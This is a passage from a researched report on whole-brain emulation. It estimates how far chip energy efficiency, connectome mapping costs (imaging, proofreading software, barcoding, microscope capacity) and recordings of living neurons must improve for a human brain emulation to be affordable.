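| Electrophysiology (10²² FLOP/s) | 100 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | 5 billion |

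At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 18 megawatts costs about $16 million a year, which is small for a project that spends $1 billion on chips. Electricity for an electrophysiology model would cost about $90 billion a year. The model would draw more than twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2024, which the International Energy Agency estimates at about 47 gigawatts. Sandberg's 2014 model gave a similar range. Most of its scenarios needed far more power than a brain, and some needed more than the world's total electricity production.

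The Graphcore figure is probably too low for a whole brain. It covers only the chips, not the cooling or the computers that control them, and the benchmark doesn't include learning. Graphcore's chips also hold all their data in fast memory next to the processor cores, which takes up a lot of space. Holding a whole brain's synapses would take about 5.7 million chips. If they worked together as well as four do, they would run 22.7 times faster than real time and draw about 410 megawatts. Synchronizing millions of chips would almost certainly take more energy per event.

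Some comparisons make the brain's advantage look much smaller. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds the brain about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as today's digital hardware. It measures efficiency in FLOP per joule, which requires assigning the brain a number of FLOP. But a computer that emulates a brain has to calculate what each synapse does, and that can take far more energy than the synapse itself uses.

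### Specialised chips and better programs

Neuromorphic hardware copies some features of nervous systems, such as keeping memory close to the processors and communicating through spikes. Ho and colleagues' limit assumes digital chips with separate memory, so it doesn't apply to all neuromorphic hardware. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected results for the cortex benchmark on many kinds of hardware, and Schöfmann and colleagues added newer results.

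| Year | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 Intel processors | 2.5 | 9,900 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4,400 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 600 |
| 2022 | 2 AMD processors | 0.67 | 330 |
| 2023 | 1 graphics card (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 74 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable chips | 0.05 | 48 |
| 2024 | 1 reprogrammable chip | 0.79 | 21 |
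| 2026 | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 | 13 |

The energy per event fell about 750-fold in eight years. The gain is real and very large, but the exact factor is unreliable because some groups measured whole systems and others only the chips. Energy per event is unlikely to keep falling at the same pace, because the early programs were poorly suited to their hardware and researchers could fix that only once.

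SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester, shows how much software can improve performance. Between 2018 and 2019, on the same type of chip, better software and twice as many boards made the benchmark run 20 times faster and use a seventh of the energy.

It also shows why claims based on easy tests deserve suspicion. According to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), earlier tests had put SpiNNaker's energy use at 20 or 110 nanojoules per event, but the first run of the cortex benchmark took 5,900. (Senk and colleagues list 4,400 for the 2018 study.)

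The Graphcore chips, which hold the speed record, weren't designed to simulate brains. Schöfmann and colleagues got their result by dividing the processor cores into groups, so the program sends each spike only to the cores that store the relevant synapses. However, the method scales poorly across chips. The simulation ran at 22.7 times real time on four chips but 15.6 times on eight.

Analogue chips go further by using electronic circuits that behave like neurons, so no processor has to calculate each neuron's voltage step by step. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, runs 10,000 times faster than real time and uses about 12 nanojoules per event, but only on a reduced version of the benchmark. Each second-generation chip holds 131,072 synapses, so a human brain would need about three billion chips. Senk and colleagues report that a successor to SpiNNaker is expected to be about ten times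 as efficient as the original, but this figure does not come from a benchmark.

The energy needed to move data limits how far the energy per event can fall. Schöfmann and colleagues store 7 bytes, or 56 bits, for each synapse. According to Ho and colleagues, reading a bit from ordinary separate memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching one synapse's data takes about 280. Cutting the energy per event a hundredfold would leave only 130 picojoules for the entire event, so the data would have to stay on the chip. Moving a bit from one side of the chip to the other takes 0.6 picojoules, or 34 for all the synapse's data. That would allow a reduction of nearly 400-fold, and lowering the voltage to 0.2 volts might extend it to several thousandfold. This estimate is generous because it counts only the energy used to move the synapse's data once.

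Senk and colleagues put the brain's energy use at 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event, 17,000 to 700,000 times less than the Graphcore chips use. Physics therefore allows synaptic events to use that little energy, but a programmable machine may need more to simulate them.

### Lower precision

Shorter numbers take less energy to store and multiply. If the energy used for arithmetic rises with the square of a number's length, as Ho and colleagues assume, then switching from 32 to 16 bits cuts it to a quarter.

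Brain simulations may gain much less. Schöfmann and colleagues stored each synapse's strength as a 16-bit number, which halved the memory needed for the strengths. The simulation still passed its statistical tests, but it ran no faster because the chip handles data in blocks of at least 32 bits and the program had to spend time realigning the shorter numbers.

Those tests can't show that lower precision is safe for an emulation. Senk and colleagues report that replacing the strengths of all the synapses in a population with their average leaves the benchmark's correlation measures unchanged. If a brain stores memories partly in the strengths of individual synapses, a model could lose all those memories and still pass. One group also saved memory by generating the benchmark's random connections as needed instead of storing them, a shortcut that a real brain's wiring rules out.

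### Reversible computing and other proposals

Landauer's limit applies to operations that lose information. A reversible chip keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can use less energy than the limit. To do so, it also has to recover the electrical energy that ordinary chips turn into heat each time a transistor switches. Its circuits do this by moving charge gradually and passing it back and forth, so each cycle needs only a little added energy.

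The British company Vaire has built a test chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, which fits that saving, and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. Kahn (2025), in Fortune, noted that nobody had independently verified Vaire's early claim that its technology could halve electricity use.

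A multiplier of 1.4 is far below 100. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the first chip's logic simple and unoptimised, and would aim for competitive performance with the second. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but nothing it has shown yet makes this likely.

Reversible chips might suit an emulation fairly well. They save more energy when they run slowly, and a program that can divide its work among many chips doesn't need each one to be fast. But slower chips mean more chips, which raises the cost and makes communication harder. Brain models also discard information. An integrate-and-fire neuron resets its voltage after every spike, and a reversible program would have to keep the old value or undo the steps that led to it.

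Some proposed designs might bring much larger gains. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) describes a design by the company Extropic and researchers at MIT that would use random heat fluctuations to compute. They claim it could be up to 10,000 times more efficient for certain AI tasks, but so far they have only an architecture and simulations. It isn't clear that the design would help simulate a network of neurons.

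### From energy to cost

For an emulation project, the energy limit matters mostly because it sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. If they also became 207 times as efficient, the electricity would cost $14.50 and the total would fall about 2,300-fold. Allowing for one standard deviation either way, the largest possible fall is between 450-fold and 11,000-fold.

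Chip prices could still fall a long way. Ho and colleagues say that powering chips like the H100 is beginning to cost about as much as making them, before the seller's markup. If an H100 costs roughly $3,000 to make, more competition could reduce its price several-fold without any new technology.

A hundredfold gain per dollar therefore fits under the ceiling. It would require chips at least nine times as efficient as the H100, or more if the chips themselves still cost money. A millionfold gain would exceed the ceiling, because it would mean doing five years of an H100's work for about three cents. At today's electricity prices, that would require chips some 450 times as efficient as Ho and colleagues' limit. Hanson objects to assuming any floor on computing costs, and cheaper electricity would raise the ceiling, but electricity would have to become hundreds of times cheaper to make up the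 difference.

Cutting the energy used by a brain simulation a millionfold would leave 13 femtojoules for each synaptic event, slightly less than the lowest estimate for the brain itself. Landauer's limit allows this, since 13 femtojoules is enough to erase more than four million bits. But only the hundredfold reduction looks achievable with the kind of chip anyone knows how to make.

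## How much must brain scanning improve?

To map the wiring of a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron about 10,000-fold from its level in recent work on small animals. Most of that cost comes from paying people to correct software's mistakes. If the software no longer needed human correction, the required cut might shrink to a hundredfold. The hundredfold figure is extrapolated from estimates for the mouse, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet.

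### From tissue to wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers first fix the brain by flushing it with chemicals that hold its structure in place as the animal dies. They can then image it with either electrons or light.

For electron microscopy, researchers stain brain tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell boundaries visible. They then cut the tissue with a diamond knife into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each one. Some machines instead photograph the face of the block, shave off a thin layer and photograph the newly exposed face.

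Ordinary light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly, so after a 16-fold expansion, two membranes that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

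X-ray imaging can capture much thicker pieces of tissue and has resolved single synapses. But it requires a beamline at a particle accelerator, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it far less developed than the other two methods.

Software then aligns the images into a 3D volume, identifies which parts belong to the same cell and traces each cell from image to image. Even the alignment is difficult, because cutting leaves small gaps. Google used a generative AI model to fill in these gaps for a map of a male fruit fly's brain, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

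The last step is proofreading. The software makes split errors, where it breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it joins two neurons into one. People find and correct these by hand.

Long neurons are especially hard to trace. If the software has a probability p of making an error in each image, it follows a nerve fibre correctly through n images with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A one-millimetre fibre cut crosswise into 20-nanometre sections appears in 50,000 images. With an error rate of 0.001% per image, the software traces it perfectly about 61% of the time. A ten-centimetre fibre in a human brain would appear in five million images, and the software would make about 50 errors tracing it. An even chance of tracing it perfectly would require an error rate some 70 times lower.

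### How many voxels a human brain contains

A brain image consists of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, so researchers usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide.

A cubic centimetre contains 10²¹ cubic nanometres, so a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²⁴. Dividing by the volume of a voxel gives

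at 10 nanometres: 1.2 × 10²⁴ / 10³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

at 20 nanometres: 1.2 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10³) = 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels

Doubling the width of a voxel cuts the amount of imaging eightfold, which helps if the software can still trace the thinnest fibres.

At two bytes per voxel, the finer scan produces 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. That is about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, by the estimate Zanichelli and colleagues use. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) gives a hard disk price of $11 per terabyte, so storing the raw images would cost $26 billion.

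One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold with little effect on later tracing, which would bring the storage cost down to about $200 million, or $400 million to $600 million with backups. The images would also have to be sent from the microscopes to the disks. A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression, and Google has reported more than 20 times as much traffic inside its data centres. Data handling would be expensive but probably wouldn't stop the project.

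### The cost per neuron since 1986

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the 300 or so neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The team traced them by hand, which Schons estimates cost about $16,500 per neuron. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the cost of recent work at about $214 per neuron for the fruit fly and $100 for the larval zebrafish.

The cost fell 165-fold, from $16,500 to $100, over the 38 years to 2024. On average, it halved every 5.2 years, which amounts to about a 55-fold reduction every thirty years. At that pace, a 10,000-fold reduction would take nearly seventy years.

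This trend is a rough guide at best. After the worm map, the field made little progress until the 2010s, when image recognition improved, so the average rate doesn't describe any period well. The zebrafish figure comes from projects whose proofreading was still under way. If we instead use the fruit fly, whose map is finished, the fall is only 77-fold, or about 31-fold per thirty years. Zanichelli and colleagues think nobody can draw a precise trendline for tracing methods yet, because published results differ in image quality, computing power and how completely each team reconstructed its neurons.

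Another difficulty is that the amount of work per neuron varies widely. Proofreading one fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. The target of $0.01 is 100,000 times lower and would take about 86 years to reach at the historical pace.

The figure of $1,000 is probably too high for an average mouse neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the 40-hour estimate is for the local branches of pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest neurons to trace. At $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, 40 hours costs $400, though customers of a reconstruction service may pay $500 to $1,000. Estimates for the whole mouse brain imply an even lower average.

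### The Wellcome estimate for a mouse

The most detailed of these estimates comes from a 2023 study by Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. According to Schons, the study estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

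Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. The female fruit fly brain took an estimated 33, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, so Wellcome's figure implies that the average mouse neuron takes roughly three hours to proofread, six times as long as a fly neuron. The cost works out to $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

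E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation working on cheaper connectomes, adapted the same study and added $400 million a year for two years of aligning and tracing the images. It says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, but on these figures its share is between 86% and 95%.

Even if proofreading were free, a mouse connectome would cost about $1.1 billion on these figures, only 7 to 20 times less than with proofreading included. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at the same cost per cubic millimetre, a human connectome would cost about $2.6 trillion. To cut costs a hundredfold, researchers also need much cheaper imaging and tracing.

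Tracing has already become much faster. Schons estimates that in 2022, processing a scan of a mouse brain would have taken 1,000 graphics chips 226 years. The same number of newer chips, running better algorithms, would now take one or two years.

### Software that corrects its own errors

The most promising result on proofreading comes from PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. It first generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second model, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, then uses a larger region to score how plausible each resulting shape is. Real neurons have typical branching patterns, curves and proportions, so the model can reject many joins that a person would otherwise have to undo.

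According to Schons, PATHFINDER increases the amount of tissue a person can proofread in an hour from about 800 cubic micrometres to 67,200, an 84-fold improvement. The starting figure seems pessimistic, because at that rate a mouse brain would take about 310,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each to proofread, three times Wellcome's estimate. Measured against Wellcome's estimate, the improvement is closer to 27-fold.

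It would still greatly reduce the labor in a mouse project. At the new speed, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, and cost $74 million at $10 an hour.

Even with an 84-fold improvement, the same calculation implies that proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or nine million person-years, and cost about $180 billion. Proofreading would have to become hundreds of times faster again to fit within a $1 billion budget and leave money for anything else. In practice, people could check only a tiny sample of the neurons.

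The 84-fold figure also comes from a single set of high-quality images. Zanichelli and colleagues think the figure would change the economics of the field if other teams confirmed it on other data. Torn or missing slices cause many of the errors people have to fix, and a project that cuts millions of slices will probably have more of these defects than a carefully prepared sample.

Some independent evidence suggests that software can take over much of the work. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, a program that follows nerve fibres through the images and corrects splits. Its developers estimated that it cost 400 times less than equally accurate human annotation. Zanichelli and colleagues report a smaller gain on a newer scan of mouse tissue, where better images and tracing made proofreading one type of neuron five times more efficient. They expect this could reduce the cost of proofreading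 a difficult cortical neuron to about $80.

Researchers who build these tools don't consider the problem solved. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, call the cost of manual correction the current bottleneck in scaling up connectomes from electron microscopy. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, still describe proofreading as the step that limits the speed of the work. They released 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders, from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, which should help other groups train software to avoid the mistakes that people now correct by hand.

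### Barcodes

E11 Bio instead makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Researchers expand the tissue fivefold, then stain and photograph the proteins over several rounds. The combination works like a barcode, so if the software loses a fibre at a damaged slice, it can look for the same barcode on the other side.

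E11 Bio tested this on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than single-colour methods, and that the software could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow about 262,000 combinations, so nearly 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each barcode on average. Most of those neurons would be far apart, which makes the shared barcodes less of a problem. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues consider 25 proteins and calculate that about ten million of the 86 billion neurons would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

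Barcodes might also allow coarser images. A brain divided into voxels 50 nanometres wide has 125 times fewer voxels than one divided into voxels 10 nanometres wide. But the microscope has to photograph each protein separately, so with 18 proteins, total imaging falls only about sevenfold.

The main obstacle is getting the barcodes into neurons. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for injection into the bloodstream reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells, which leaves most cells without a barcode. The neurons also have to make the barcode proteins while they are alive. This is routine in laboratory mice, but a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. Barcodes could therefore make a mouse connectome affordable without helping much with a human one.

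### Microscope-years

Even with perfect software, emulating a brain requires photographing all of it. The table shows how many microscope-years (the work one microscope does in a year) it would take to scan a human brain and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. The last column gives the purchase price of enough microscopes to scan a human brain in ten years.

| Method | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) | Microscopes for a ten-year human scan |
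|---|---|---|---|
| Converted electron microscope, 2020 | 1,500 | 3.6 million | $90 billion |
| 61-beam electron microscope, 2024 | 438 | 1.05 million | $420 billion |
| Beam-deflecting electron microscope, 2024 (projected) | 140 | 333,000 | $17 billion |
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 | $76 billion or more |
| Expansion, standard light microscope, 2025 | 370 | 890,000 | Unknown |
| Expansion, fast light microscope (hypothetical) | 7 | 16,500 | $0.4 billion |

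The first three rows use Collins and colleagues' speeds and prices. The other speeds come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The price for the 91-beam machine assumes that it costs at least as much as the 61-beam version, which costs about $4 million. The methods use voxels of different shapes, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Several of these figures are optimistic. The 2024 beam-deflecting microscope saves a lot of time by steering its beam across nine neighbouring tiles before the stage has to move. Its developers expect it to run 65% of the time, but the table's figure seems to be based on continuous operation. Allowing for stoppages raises the total for a human brain to about 490,000 microscope-years and the price to $24 billion.

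In a second estimate for the 91-beam machine, Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years instead of 80.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that maintaining such a machine for three to five years costs about as much as buying it. Ten years of maintenance would raise the total cost from the $17 billion purchase price to between $50 billion and $70 billion.

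Preparing the slices also takes time. Collins and colleagues calculate that one automated slicing machine of the kind used with these microscopes would need 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain. At the same speed, a human brain would take one machine more than 20,000 years, so finishing in a decade would require about 2,000 machines. Wider knives would reduce that number.

Expansion microscopy does not yet match the two fastest electron microscopes in the table, because it needs more microscope-years. The fifth row comes from LICONN, a 2025 method that expands tissue about 16-fold and produces images good enough to trace every neuron in a sample. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap light microscope, so a faster one could greatly reduce the imaging time.

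A light microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, more than 50 times LICONN's rate, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It has only worked with tissue expanded three- or fourfold, which isn't enough to trace every neuron. If it could image LICONN's samples at full speed, 1,650 of these microscopes could scan a human brain in ten years.

Nobody has shown that this combination works. Expanding a sample 16-fold in each dimension spreads its fluorescent molecules through 4,096 times the volume, which may leave it too dim to photograph at that speed. Each additional protein label would also need another imaging pass.

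The size of an expanded brain is also a problem. Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24-fold would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh 19 tonnes. Researchers would have to cut the brain into sections, and current methods expand sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick. A human brain would yield more than 2,000 such sections, each two to three metres across after a 16-fold expansion. The software can also lose track of a fibre at each cut.

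### Where the hundredfold gap comes from

Assuming that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. He multiplies that by 1,000 to estimate about $100 billion for a first human connectome. Later ones would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already exist. To fit a budget of $1 billion, the cost of the first human connectome would have to fall by a factor of 100.

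The multiplication behind the $100 billion estimate is loose. "Low hundreds of millions" times 1,000 is at least $100 billion and could be several times more. The factor of 1,000 is roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, but imaging and storage costs depend on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. In his guide, Schons puts the cost of each additional mouse connectome at $30 million to $90 million, excluding the initial equipment. Scaling that by volume gives $72 billion to $216 billion, so $100 billion is defensible but closer to the low end.

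| Basis for the estimate | Cost of a human connectome | Multiplier at $1 billion | Multiplier at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent proofreading, $1,000 per neuron | $86 trillion | 86,000 | 8,600 |
| Small animals, $100 per neuron | $8.6 trillion | 8,600 | 860 |
| Wellcome's mouse estimate without proofreading, scaled by volume | $2.6 trillion | 2,600 | 260 |
| Proofreading alone at PATHFINDER's speed | $180 billion | 180 | 18 |
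| Schons, with proofreading automated | $100 billion | 100 | 10 |

If costs kept halving every 5.2 years, they would take about 34 years to fall a hundredfold and about 17 to fall tenfold. But that trend mostly reflects the falling cost of human labour per neuron. Once software does that work, the cost will depend on microscopes and computing, which may improve at different rates.

The computing needed to trace a human brain looks manageable. If a mouse brain takes 1,000 chips one to two years to trace, a human brain would take 2.4 million to 4.8 million chip-years. An H100 costs about $33,000 over five years, including electricity, so tracing would cost $16 billion to $32 billion today. Tracing programs are neural networks, so they can use special circuits that brain models can't. Even at the slower rate at which graphics chips improved from 2015 to 2022, the cost would fall 32-fold, to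 between $500 million and $1 billion, in about 18 years. Better algorithms could shorten that.

The trend for microscopes is harder to judge. Imaging speed per dollar rose about 3.7-fold between the 2020 and 2024 machines in the table, after allowing for the newer one's stoppages. That is a doubling roughly every two years, much faster than the cost per neuron has fallen. However, this figure compares one completed scan with one projection, and the gain came largely from moving the stage less often, which engineers can't keep repeating. Another large improvement probably depends on making expansion microscopy fast.

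### Progress towards a mouse connectome

A complete mouse connectome would be the first real test of these extrapolations. The largest blocks of mammalian brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to trace every neuron are about one cubic millimetre, a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. One of them, from the visual cortex of a mouse, was imaged for the MICrONS project, which also recorded the neurons' activity. Schons says the project cost $100 million, mostly for the connectome. He now expects that a similar sum could pay for the connectome of an entire mouse brain, which would make each cubic millimetre about 500 times cheaper.

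By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in the MICrONS block. In a similar block of human cortex, they had finished proofreading about 100 of 16,000.

The next step is about ten times larger. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of 11 projects over five years. In one, the Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two 91-beam microscopes. Another, led by Harvard, aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus for $33 million. Changes in American research funding seem to have disrupted it in early 2025, although Zanichelli and colleagues say the technical work appears to be continuing.

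The programme's longer-term goal is to have the infrastructure for a whole mouse connectome by 2033. In 2023, Wellcome recommended that researchers aim for a complete mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. It has since funded a British group to map complete vertebrate brains and then the mouse brain, as Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) describes.

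The largest finished map so far covers the male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that the map appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026 and that human experts still had to check and correct the software's work. Schons reports that the team mapping a larval zebrafish had expected to finish the full connectome in 2026. The news article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* reported that researchers were still building it that September.

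## How much must the recording of living neurons improve?

Recording every neuron in a human brain at once would require roughly one to ten million times the data rate of today's best recordings. Under most measured growth rates, that increase would take 50 to 150 years, and progress would probably hit physical limits first. But if researchers can learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from a scan, recordings might need to improve less than tenfold.

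### What the recordings are for

Researchers use some recordings to set the numbers that a connectome leaves open, and hold others back to test the finished model.

Recording neurons is often not enough to show which ones drive others. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both. Researchers can find out by switching A off with light and seeing whether B still fires. Zanichelli and colleagues want to do this systematically in small animals to produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. If each test stimulates one neuron and records the rest, mapping a worm would take about 300 tests and mapping a human brain 86 billion. At one test a second, the human brain would take about 2,700 years.

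### Electrodes, calcium and voltage

An electrode detects the small voltage changes that a spike causes just outside a neuron. It can time spikes to within microseconds, according to *Linking brain activity across scales with simultaneous opto- and electrophysiology*. Each electrode picks up several neurons, so software has to work out which spike came from which cell. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers don't agree on how to do this, and that the usual methods favour cells with large or frequent spikes. The best electrode recordings cover several thousand neurons.

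Calcium imaging covers far more neurons. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. A microscope films the glow. Calcium levels change much more slowly than voltage, so several spikes can appear as one flash.

The largest calcium recordings use light beads microscopy, which splits each laser pulse into 30 beams that focus at different depths. The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain* describes a recording of more than a million neurons in about 16 cubic millimetres of tissue, or about 3% of a mouse brain's volume.

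Voltage imaging uses a protein whose brightness follows the neuron's voltage, so it can show single spikes. The signal is weak because the protein's brightness changes by only about 10%, while the brightness of calcium indicators often changes by more than 50%. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that refocuses by moving a mirror weighing a hundredth of a gram, which is much faster than moving a heavy lens. The microscope imaged 30 layers of the brain 200.8 times a second. It recorded usable signals from 12,935 to 19,039 neurons in each of four fish, or up to about a quarter of the brain's neurons.

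### The size of the gap

The multiplier of 860,000 from Schons's figures assumes 200 samples a second from every human neuron, against 20 a second from a million neurons today, or 2 × 10⁷ in total. (His article rounds today's rate down to 10⁶, which would make the multiplier 17 million.)

Even 2 × 10⁷ seems too high for a single recording. *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that light beads microscopy samples each neuron only about twice a second when it covers a million neurons. That gives a total of 2 × 10⁶ samples per second and a multiplier of 8.6 million. Wang and colleagues' best fish recording reached 3.8 × 10⁶ samples per second, for a multiplier of 4.5 million.

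The requirement is uncertain too. Zanichelli and colleagues chose the figure of 200 samples a second for a chart comparing recording methods, as a compromise between fast electrodes and slow calcium signals. They didn't derive it from an analysis of what an emulation needs. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* sets the minimum for detecting spikes with electrodes at 1,000 samples a second, which would make every multiplier here five times larger. Voltage imaging can detect spikes at 200 samples a second, but can time them only to within about five milliseconds.

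A count of samples also treats one neuron sampled 200 times as equal to 100 neurons sampled twice, although only the higher sampling rate could show the order in which neurons fire. It also leaves out noise and the length of the recording. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) makes a similar point about simpler charts of neuron counts, because "recording from N neurons" now means different things for different methods.

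### How fast recording has improved

Schons estimates that data rates have grown a thousandfold in 40 years, but the growth calculated from his own inputs is larger. Electrodes in the 1980s sampled about five cells 200 times a second, for a total of 1,000 samples per second. Reaching 2 × 10⁷ samples per second is therefore a 20,000-fold gain. With light beads microscopy at two samples a second per cell, the gain is 2,000-fold.

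Other estimates vary widely. In 2011, Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once with electrodes had doubled every 7.4 years for five decades. Ten years later, Urai and colleagues found that the trend had held. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that Stevenson has since shortened his estimate to six years. It also contains a newer analysis of recordings made after 1990, in which the number of neurons doubled every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging.

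Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the sampling rate, and find that this product has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary from the same project, reports only a fivefold gain per decade since the 1980s. The table shows how long each trend, if it continued, would take to produce an 860,000-fold gain.

| Trend | What it measures | Doubling time (years) | Thirty-year gain | Years to gain 860,000-fold |
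|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording | Neurons, electrodes | 7.4 | 17 | 146 |
| Stevenson's update | Neurons, electrodes | 6.0 | 32 | 118 |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | Neurons, electrodes | 5.2 | 55 | 103 |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025* | Data acquisition | 4.3 | 125 | 85 |
| Schons's inputs, at two samples a second | Samples per second | 3.6 | 300 | 72 |
| Schons's inputs, at 20 samples a second | Samples per second | 2.8 | 1,700 | 55 |
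| Zanichelli and colleagues | Samples per second | 2.6 | 3,400 | 50 |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | Neurons, imaging | 1.6 | 440,000 | 32 |

If the gap is ten times larger, each trend needs another 3.3 doublings, which adds between five and 25 years. Electrodes also start further behind, at 5,000 neurons. They would need a 17-million-fold gain to cover a human brain, which would take 125 years even at the faster rate of one doubling every 5.2 years.

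Only the imaging trend would nearly close the gap in thirty years, and it is the least reliable. It counts neurons regardless of how often the microscope samples them, so a group can extend the trend by imaging more cells less often. The record has also stalled at about a million neurons, which light beads microscopy reached in 2021 and Zanichelli and colleagues still reported in 2025. A doubling time of 1.6 years would have produced nearly six million by then.

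*NeuroAI for AI Safety* predicts that imaging will reach ten million neurons in 2035 if the trend continues. Reaching 86 billion would then take another 13 doublings, or until about 2056. But the paper also predicts that as imaging approaches whole-brain coverage, researchers will work on recording cleaner signals instead of more neurons.

Urai and colleagues were more cautious, estimating in 2021 that recording every neuron in a mouse brain was between two decades and a century away. Recording every neuron in a human brain, which has about 1,200 times as many, would take another ten doublings, or 16 years at the fastest rate in the table and 76 at the slowest.

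### Why the trends may stop

A living brain has to stay intact, which limits every recording method, whereas researchers can cut a dead brain into slices and photograph it for years. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a 2013 analysis of the mouse brain, concluded that all existing approaches needed to improve by orders of magnitude.

The main obstacle to imaging is that brain tissue scatters light, so making deeper neurons glow takes more laser power. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* explains that light beads microscopy compensates by increasing the power of its beams exponentially with depth. If the power needed doubled every tenth of a millimetre, reaching half a millimetre would take 32 times the power needed at the surface. The centre of a human brain is several centimetres deep, and reaching even five millimetres would take about 10¹⁵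 times the surface power.

More power also heats and damages tissue, and light beads microscopy already works near the highest exposure living tissue can tolerate. Raising the sampling rate from two samples a second to 200 would take about 100 times as much light if each sample needed the same amount. Several microscopes side by side could cover most of a mouse's cortex, as *Multiregion neuronal activity* suggests, but they would still sample slowly and wouldn't image any deeper.

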